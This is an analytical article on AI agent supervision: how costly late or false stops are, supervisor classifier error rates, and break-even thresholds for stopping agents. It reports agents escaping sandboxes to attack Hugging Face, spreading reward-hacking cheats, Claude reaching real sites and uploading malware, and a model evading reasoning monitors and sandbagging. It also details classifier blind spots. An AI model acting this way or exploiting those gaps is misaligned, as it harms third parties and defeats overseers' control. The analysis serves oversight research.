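Hugging Face also had to replace credentials and investigate an intrusion into its production systems. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defenses, though this was not an estimate of the damage.

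Stopping the test on June 27 would have wasted some of OpenAI's computing and delayed a result. The investigation probably cost many times more, even by the lowest estimate. The late response also led to a two-week pause that halted harmless training unrelated to ExploitGym. A missed stop can therefore cause some of the same losses as a false stop, on a larger scale.

### Why the cost can grow faster than the delay

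If one agent does a steady amount of damage, stopping it after 16 hours instead of 8 doubles the harm. The calculation changes if misbehaving agents draw in others. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent starts misbehaving and the number doubles every two hours. If each does the same damage per hour, the total harm is proportional to the hours that all of them have spent misbehaving. When the number doubles every *d* hours, that total after *t* hours is

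(*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1).

After 8 hours, 16 agents are misbehaving and have done so for a combined total of about 43 hours. After 16 hours, there are 256 and the total is about 736 hours, so doubling the delay has multiplied the harm by 17.

In practice, growth slows as the supply of agents runs out. METR reports that more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of its first message, which is over five doublings. Growing from 50 to about 1,200 took fewer than five more doublings over the rest of the five days, and depended partly on OpenAI launching new batches of agents. Stopping the agents would have been most valuable in the first few hours, when there was the least activity to detect.

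Access can grow in a similar way, because each stolen credential may open systems that hold more credentials. Some harm also becomes permanent at a particular moment. For example, stopping an agent can prevent the loss of a private file only until the agent copies it. Long runs also add to the risk. OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work on ExploitGym, the more likely the agent was to end up on the message board. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed there.

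*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that measured how misbehavior spreads. Vaid used the same kind of faulty test as in the comparison of solo agents and teams, and showed some agents a teammate's cheat and others only honest work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the shared file, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

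Catching the cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would stop the spread.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the file marked it as accepted. This is the most direct experimental evidence that an intervention can lose most of its effect if it comes late.

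Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors, and placed one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This is weaker causal evidence than the comparisons between labels, because Vaid did not control who had a cheating neighbor after the first round. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

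The results may not carry over to every group of agents. Vaid used one OpenAI model for most of the experiments and planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. The habit also faded in some conditions, and on a second problem every agent in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had first seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, so replacing an agent that had seen an accepted cheat removed most of the effect.

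A Google DeepMind experiment had a similar outcome, although nobody had planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to make unproven mathematical statements pass an automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

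METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the Hugging Face attack began quickly joined the attack. This is weaker evidence of contagion than it seems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have helped them do what they were already inclined to do. A few declined to take part, and some acted against the others. Whether the agents picked up the misbehavior on the board or arrived inclined to it matters less to someone deciding when to stop a group than to a researcher, because the board let the agents pool their discoveries either way.

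### Missed stops that cost little

In most of the cases AI companies have disclosed, agents that were not stopped in time did much less damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and in some cases used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact."

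On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

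That was 81 days after the tip, compared with 68 days between the first note OpenAI's agents left and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The longer delay did far less harm because Claude had submitted only one form and nothing further depended on it. It was also partly luck that a spam filter caught the tip. If a detective had received it, it could have wasted police time or given a grieving family false hope. A rule for stopping agents therefore has to consider the harm an action could plausibly have done.

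Other incidents at Anthropic fall between these extremes. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Claude reached the open internet during security tests and compromised three real organizations. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before its removal. In a later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Terminating a worker after such an upload does not protect anyone who later installs the package.

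Anthropic's responses also limited harmless work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new Anthropic classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October review. That restriction covers all of these evaluations, including those in which Claude would have done nothing wrong.

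The harm from failing to stop an agent in time ranges from a form in a spam folder to millions of dollars and weeks of lost research. Much of the difference comes from what the worker can reach, whether anyone can undo its actions, and whether other agents can see or build on its work. The Philadelphia agent could send information to strangers, but it sent one message and no other agent built on it. OpenAI's agents had a route into other companies' systems, copied data that nobody could take back, and shared each discovery with hundreds of other agents. An operator can assess most of this before a run begins, without knowing whether the worker will misbehave, and can decide then which runs a supervisor should stop on weaker evidence. But the assessment is reliable only if the barriers it assumes hold, and they did not for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were supposed to have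 no internet access and no contact with one another.

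## How often the supervisor is right

An operator who decides in advance to stop some runs on weaker evidence needs to know how weak that evidence is. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the supervisors in their coding tools, and outside researchers have tested Anthropic's. For auto mode, the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code, published miss rates range from about 6 to 81 percent. The rates differ mostly because testers chose different actions, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which actions were tested.

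### What the companies measured

Anthropic tested both steps of auto mode, a quick filter and a slower pass that rechecks the filter's flags, on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The filter, which was instructed to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless calls, while the full system flagged 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the filter missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7 percent.

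The published rates imply that the slower pass releases about 95 percent of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11 percent of its correct flags. That tradeoff is good when almost everything a worker does is harmless.

A sample of 10,000 calls is large enough to place the false-positive rate between roughly 0.3 and 0.5 percent for Anthropic's own staff, though the rate may differ at other companies. The miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 overreaching actions. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic drew these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

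In a sample of OpenAI's internal runs from March 2026, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. If the users were always right, its false-positive rate was 0.9 percent. But users who approve by reflex also approve some dangerous requests, so a few of Auto-review's refusals may have been correct.

Real traffic at OpenAI contained too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so the team used synthetic ones. Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of overreach cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3 percent of cases in which planted instructions had hijacked the worker, or 90.2 percent when deletions and data tampering are included. The team says that Auto-review mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers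 often agreed.

Most Codex actions never reach Auto-review, and it refused about 0.07 percent of all Codex actions. We therefore can't conclude from its 0.9 percent and auto mode's 0.4 percent that Auto-review interrupts harmless work twice as often.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to test its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on the same 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Without a supervisor, 19.03 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against the Claude models, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. Auto-review and the Codex sandbox together cut the success rate by about 70 percent, so this test is better evidence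 for OpenAI's supervisor than for Anthropic's. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that an action was dangerous, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites the shared history of a code repository), but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might have said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier assumed that the approval covered later actions too. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

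Anthropic chose to show the classifier the user's messages and the worker's commands. When Anthropic added the worker's messages and the output of its commands, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design has a known gap. If the user never mentioned job "abc123," the classifier can't tell whether the worker looked the name up or made it up.

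In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues stress-tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, varying how specific each request was, how many targets it covered and how much was at stake. In a vague request, the user might mention only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention." The user had authorized cancelling one job, but another with almost the same name was off limits.

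The worker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorized actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode therefore blocked 19.0 percent of the unauthorized actions and 19.8 percent of the authorized ones. On these tasks, a block gave almost no information about whether the worker had done anything wrong.

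Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project directory, which auto mode doesn't review because version control can normally undo them. In the test, workers often couldn't find the usual command for a task, so they edited the files that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. Of those edits, 51 were unauthorized. The test exaggerates the problem for ordinary programming, where editing a local list doesn't delete anything on a remote server, but the problem does apply to teams that control live systems through files in the project.

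The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It missed 64 of 91 unauthorized ones (70.3 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (31.9 percent). Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to how sweeping a command looks without checking that the user authorized each target. Checking would require information about the system's state, such as who owns which job, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the command output that contains it. For requests involving production systems and other high-impact targets, auto mode was stricter but no better at telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones. The miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 percent, while the false-positive rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent.

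The 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent are compatible, as Ji and colleagues point out. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, whereas the stress test used vague requests and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An AI judge labeled more than half of the actions in the stress test unauthorized, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The results describe auto mode as it was in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. Even so, 17 percent is probably too optimistic for workers that tidy up shared resources in response to vague requests.

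### Harm that the command does not show

The text of some commands doesn't show what they will do. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project file lists under that name, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the worker to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

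Under auto mode, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9 percent of the twins. These figures reflect Anthropic's rules and design more than its product, because the researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the worker and an OpenAI model as the classifier. When they replaced only the classifier with their own system, Caper, harm fell to 6.9 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocks to 2.0 percent of the twins.

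Caper runs each command in an isolated container that it can restore, and gives the reviewing model a short report of what happened. A further comparison, outside Claude Code, shows why this works. When the same reviewing model saw only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, and 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When a model predicted the command's effects, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins because a prediction left it unsure. With a report of the actual effects, the reviewer blocked only 1.0 percent of the twins, and 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

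Such a trial run covers only what happens inside the container. Restoring the container can't take back a message already sent to another company's server, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network during the trial. They didn't test tools that can detect a trial run and behave well until it is over.

Better evidence can improve simpler rules too. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested rules for stopping a worker from changing a database record that someone else has since altered. A rule that refused the change whenever the record's version number had changed blocked 80 percent of the harmless cases. A rule that rechecked the conditions that made the change safe blocked none of the harmless cases. It stopped every unsafe change in the situations the researchers had described, but let through all five hazards they had left out.

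### The human baseline

These error rates should be judged against those of whatever the supervisor replaces. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

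Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and the tester refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a tired person clicking through the same prompts added almost nothing as a second check.

However, the testers were not working on their own code and had little reason to care if something broke. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they did not know what the study was measuring. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier probably did better on them than it would on ambiguous cases, which it finds hardest. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic does not report a false-positive rate for either side.

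The study is therefore a fair comparison with someone approving dozens of routine prompts, but not with an engineer studying a single risky change. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those under auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who turn on auto mode may give Claude different work.

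### How many flags are correct

To decide what a flag should be allowed to trigger, an operator needs the precision, and none of these studies can supply it for someone else's workers. It depends on the base rate *b*, the miss rate *m* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The top line is the share of all actions that are dangerous and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that are flagged at all. With Anthropic's rates of 17 percent for misses and 0.4 percent for false positives, 10,000 actions give these results:

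| Dangerous actions | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 36 | 96% |

The supervisor is equally good in every row, yet with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, about five of every six flags are wrong.

The same calculation works with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by (1 − *m*)/*f*, which is about 208 for the full auto mode system. An action from the second row has odds of 1 to 999 before a flag and about 1 to 5 after one. The quick filter alone multiplies the odds by only 11, so it would raise about 850 false flags to catch 9 dangerous actions, a precision near 1 percent. In the stress test the multiplier was slightly below 1, so a flag was no evidence that an action was dangerous.

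Precision also depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the miss rate. With 10 dangerous actions, precision stays between about 15 and 19 percent for true miss rates from 9 to 30 percent, the range consistent with the 52 cases. If an operator's own workers trigger false flags ten times as often as Anthropic's do, precision falls to 2 percent. The small sample is therefore only a minor problem when deciding how far to trust a flag, though it is a serious one when estimating how much harm will get through.

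If the supervisor wrongly flags 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a worker that takes 300 of them has about a 70 percent chance of being flagged at least once, assuming that the errors are independent.

### Trying out a supervisor without power

An operator can measure these rates on its own workers before letting the supervisor stop anything. The supervisor judges every action and records what it would have blocked, while the workers carry on as before. The 99.1 percent figure for Auto-review came from a similar exercise, which compared its decisions with approvals users had already given. Harmful actions go ahead during a live trial, so it is safest to use recordings of past runs or leave an existing safeguard on.

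People then label each flag as correct or false, and the share labeled correct is the supervisor's precision. At Anthropic's rates, 10,000 actions produce about 50 flags, few enough to examine carefully. The labelers need information the supervisor lacked, such as what the user meant and what the action turned out to do. It also helps to mix in some unflagged actions without telling the labelers which were flagged, because people who know the supervisor flagged an action may be inclined to agree.

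Measuring how often a supervisor is right requires labeling its stops as correct or mistaken, not just counting them. Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a refusal. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but a classifier that was wrong every time it refused could produce the same figure.

*Automating Operational Decisions in Real-time* (Sanden, 2015) describes Netflix's early system for removing faulty servers. The software compared servers doing the same job, identified those whose measurements had few close neighbors, and could then terminate them or take them out of service. Each service's owner specified how many outliers to expect, and the software adjusted its settings to match. It acted on 1,395 servers in 12 weeks, including 225 in the last week, almost three times the weekly average over the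 first eight weeks. More services may have adopted the software, more servers may have failed, or the software may have acted on more healthy servers. Labeled cases would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

To measure how often a supervisor misses misbehavior, the operator can plant known cases in otherwise normal runs and count how many it catches. Labeling the supervisor's flags can't measure this, because missed cases are never flagged. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran such a test for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen auto mode's classifier, and kept a separate set secret to test whether the classifier had improved or had only learned the examples. In that second test, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about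 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Planted cases cover only the kinds of misbehavior that someone has thought of. OpenAI had a related difficulty testing an AI code reviewer. The test set contained only problems that people had already found, so OpenAI could not use it to tell whether the reviewer was right when it reported something new.

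The remaining step is to sample actions that the supervisor did not flag, which takes many checks because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose people check 500 random unflagged actions and find nothing wrong. By a standard approximation, three divided by the sample size, they can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.6 percent of unflagged actions are dangerous. In 10,000 actions, that still allows for up to about 60 misses, compared with 8 correct flags in the example above.

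Operators can do better by looking first where misses are likely. In a two-step design like auto mode's, that means checking actions that the quick filter flagged but the slower pass released. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, there would be about 810 of these, or 8 percent of all actions that ended up unflagged, and at Anthropic's rates they would contain about six in ten of the misses. A smaller random sample should still cover the rest, including actions exempt from review, where the unauthorized file edits in the stress test would have turned up.

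A trial in which the supervisor can't block actions can't show how workers react to being blocked. When auto mode blocked workers' restart commands in the stress test, the workers retried them one at a time, which increased the number of both actions and false positives. The rates therefore need to be checked again once the supervisor can block actions.

### Why the numbers go out of date

Netflix expected the models behind its automatic alerts to become less accurate over time. Sanden says the company tested them every night against labeled data, retrained them when performance dropped, and automatically switched to a more accurate model if there was one. Users could also report that a model had drifted, and engineers could label new examples as the services changed.

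AI workers can change more abruptly than servers, because a new model can replace the old one overnight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it sabotaged a task or deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it usually does. Even so, a supervisor that reads reasoning may miss a larger share of Astra's misbehavior than an operator measured with GPT-5.6 Sol.

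A supervisor's precision can also fall when the agents it watches behave better, which makes an old figure too high. If dangerous actions fell from 10 to 5 in 10,000 and the supervisor's error rates stayed the same, its precision would drop from 17 to 9 percent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might have behaved better, or the monitors might have missed more. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra respects its limits more often, but an operator who sees only the number of flags can't tell which happened.

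Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the worker's reasoning, so it works just as well when that reasoning becomes less informative. It can still block a dangerous command from a model that hides its intentions. But it can't catch a worker whose commands all look harmless. Anthropic notes that a monitor that reads the reasoning may be the only one that can catch such a worker.

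## How much evidence a stop needs

Suppose an operator finds that 17 percent of its supervisor's flags are correct, as in the earlier example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000. Whether the supervisor should stop a worker it flags depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false stop wastes a few minutes but a missed one lets the worker destroy a database, stopping the worker can make sense even though the flag is probably wrong.

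### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the worker is misbehaving, given everything the supervisor knows, including the flag. *F* is the harm a false stop does, such as lost work, delay and the time someone spends restarting the task. *M* is the harm a misbehaving worker does if it continues, and *a* is the share of that harm that a stop still prevents.

A stop hits a harmless worker with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F*. It hits a misbehaving worker with probability *p* and saves *aM*. On average, it does more good than harm when

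*p* × *aM* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *aM*) > *F*, so the supervisor should stop the worker when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *aM*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting *aM* for *B* and *F* for *H* gives the formula above. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

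In the invented cases below, a stop prevents half of the harm (*a* = 0.5). The last column shows the average result of acting on 100 flags, of which 17 are correct.

| Cost of a false stop (*F*) | Harm if the worker continues (*M*) | Break-even probability | Result of 100 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $50,000 | 0.8% | $408,400 saved |
| $200 | $500 | 44% | $12,350 lost |
| $10 | $50,000 | 0.04% | $424,170 saved |
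| $10 | $500 | 3.8% | $3,420 saved |

With $50,000 at risk, the flag is far above the threshold, so the supervisor should act on it even though it is wrong five times out of six. With $500 at risk, the threshold is 44 percent, and the same flag falls well below it. But if the supervisor can step in for $10, perhaps by refusing one command instead of ending the run, the threshold drops to 3.8 percent and the flag again justifies stepping in. An operator can therefore gain as much from making stops cheaper as from making the supervisor more accurate.

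Whether a stop is justified also depends on *a*. Suppose the worker has already done 99 percent of the $50,000 of damage when the flag arrives, so that *a* is 0.01. The threshold for a $200 stop is then 29 percent, and a flag that is right 17 percent of the time no longer justifies stopping the worker. A late stop needs stronger evidence than an early one because it prevents less damage. If a stop would prevent no damage, or would add to it by leaving a database half converted, no amount of evidence justifies it.

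Some stops cost the same whether or not the worker is misbehaving, for example because an engineer has to investigate each one. The condition for stopping is then *p* > *F*/(*aM*). Djulbegovic and colleagues use a version of this condition for treatments whose side effects can harm both sick and healthy patients. Using it barely changes the threshold when *M* is $50,000, but raises it from 44 to 80 percent when *M* is $500.

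Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have not widely used the original model, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones they act on. The formula may also give an operator a threshold that experienced engineers find absurd. If so, someone may have left out a harm, such as users giving up on a tool that keeps interrupting them.

### Whether a model can apply the threshold itself

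One option is to tell the supervisor how bad each kind of mistake would be and let it decide whether to stop an agent. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested a similar judgment in eight language models. Each model made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the decision to a person. The models also received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in cases of that kind.

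Without instructions about costs, the models differed widely in when they acted and when they asked. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91 percent. Two other models tended to ask at any stated accuracy.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, which means a model should act only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. Given this information and more room to reason, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B 79 percent, up from 62 percent. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the Qwen model made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on. But when the researchers withheld the stated accuracy, it made up figures and chose correctly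 only about 84 percent of the time.

These are small or older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, ordinary code can compare two numbers without error, so it is safer for the supervisor to judge what the worker is doing and for a program to apply the threshold, using the precision the operator has measured.

### Whether stopping helps

The formula assumes that a stop prevents some known share of the harm. Several experiments have tested this assumption on agents that were merely doing poor work, and interrupting them often made things worse.

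In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a "critic," a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. Both interventions are much milder than termination.

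The team ran the same tasks with and without the critic and measured three rates:

- *p*, the failure rate, is the share of tasks that fail without the critic.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of the original successes that become failures with the critic.

The critic changes the overall success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps only when

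*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

This is the break-even formula when every task is worth the same, with *d* in place of *F* and *r* in place of *aM*. However, *p* is now the failure rate before any alarm. Using a flag's precision for *p* would count the critic's accuracy twice, because *r* and *d* already reflect which tasks the critic interrupts.

The critic predicted failures very well by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. Its AUROC was 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But when an agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.1 answered questions that required combining several facts, the critic cut the agent's success rate from 64 to 38 percent, even though the critic's AUROC for that model was 0.90. With another model, GLM-4.7, the same critic lowered success on the same questions by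 at most about four percentage points.

Every disruption the team observed affected an agent that would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one case, the agent knew immediately which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search set off another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3 to 46 percent.

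A third model, Qwen-3-8B, got 57 percent of the questions right by itself, 51 percent with the critic, and 49 percent when the system intervened just as often but at random. Better predictions would not have solved the problem, since the three models would have gained only four to eight points even if the critic had known exactly which runs would fail and interrupted only those.

The team therefore recommends a trial on 50 to 100 tasks before anyone turns such a critic on. In one trial, Qwen-3-8B attempted 50 household chores in a simulator and failed about 89 percent of them. The recovery rate was about 12 percent and the disruption rate about 56 percent, which meant the critic should help if the failure rate was above 82 percent. In the full test of 202 chores, the best version raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

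That gain was statistically significant but smaller than the four points the test could reliably detect, and the team treats it only as evidence of the effect's direction. The trial's result was close. If the recovery rate had been 6 percent instead of 12, the threshold would have been 90 percent and the team would have predicted harm. The disruption rate also rests on very few cases, because at an 11 percent success rate only about five chores in 50 succeed without the critic. A trial this small can rule out a disastrous critic, but it can't reliably show whether a critic is slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

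### What survives the stop

Stopping a failing agent can work well if the next attempt inherits something useful. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that stops coding agents it predicts will fail and restarts the task with the same model. They compared restarting from scratch with letting the new agent inspect the old agent's code changes and apply or discard them. The new agent never saw the old one's reasoning, which might have led it to make the same mistake.

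At its most aggressive setting, the monitor stopped 39 percent of the runs of one model, and 59 percent of those runs would have failed anyway. The results depended heavily on the kind of restart:

| | From scratch | With the old changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs that succeeded after the restart | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Successful runs that failed after the restart | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Break-even probability | 58% | 23% |
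| Change in overall success | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |

The break-even probabilities are not in the paper, but they follow from the first two rows. With a restart from scratch, the monitor's precision of 59 percent was barely above the break-even probability, so the stops gained almost nothing. Keeping the changes lowered that probability by more than half without any improvement in the monitor. It also used more computing, raising the cost of the runs by 44 percent, compared with 18 percent for restarts from scratch.

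A restart also can't help if the task is beyond the agent. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined attempts by seven models to fix 500 software problems. A score based only on how many other models had failed on each problem predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, without any information about the run. Predictors based on the agent's work reached only about 0.62, and added nothing measurable once the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model were known. An alarm from such a predictor mostly means that the problem is hard, and it will be just as hard on the second attempt. Shi and Assunção tested fairly simple predictors, so a better one might identify runs that failed on problems the agent could have solved.

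An alternative is to train the supervisor on what its intervention would change. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated household tasks to the same point several times and tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 70 percent, handing over was best in 46 percent and quitting in 48 percent. No threshold on the risk score could separate these two groups. On 300 new tasks, with a stronger model as the expert, a controller trained on the outcomes of each option succeeded on 45 percent and handed over 35 percent. A controller that went by predicted failure succeeded on 37 percent and handed over 48 percent.

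### When even a perfect alarm costs too much

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used the same replay method to test alarms for robot arms. The robots ran in a simulator, so the team could save the complete state of a robot and its control software every few steps. They later restored each state and let the robot either continue or perform a scripted recovery, in which it froze, let go of the object if necessary, and backed away before trying again. They ran 128,340 of these replays from 1,562 task attempts.

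The team then calculated the tradeoff for a third response, stopping the attempt and resetting the robot for a fresh one. Stopping a hopeless attempt saves the time needed to finish it, while a false alarm causes an unnecessary reset and another attempt. These effects balance at the break-even false-alarm rate, which is the largest share of otherwise successful attempts that the monitor can interrupt before it does more harm than good.

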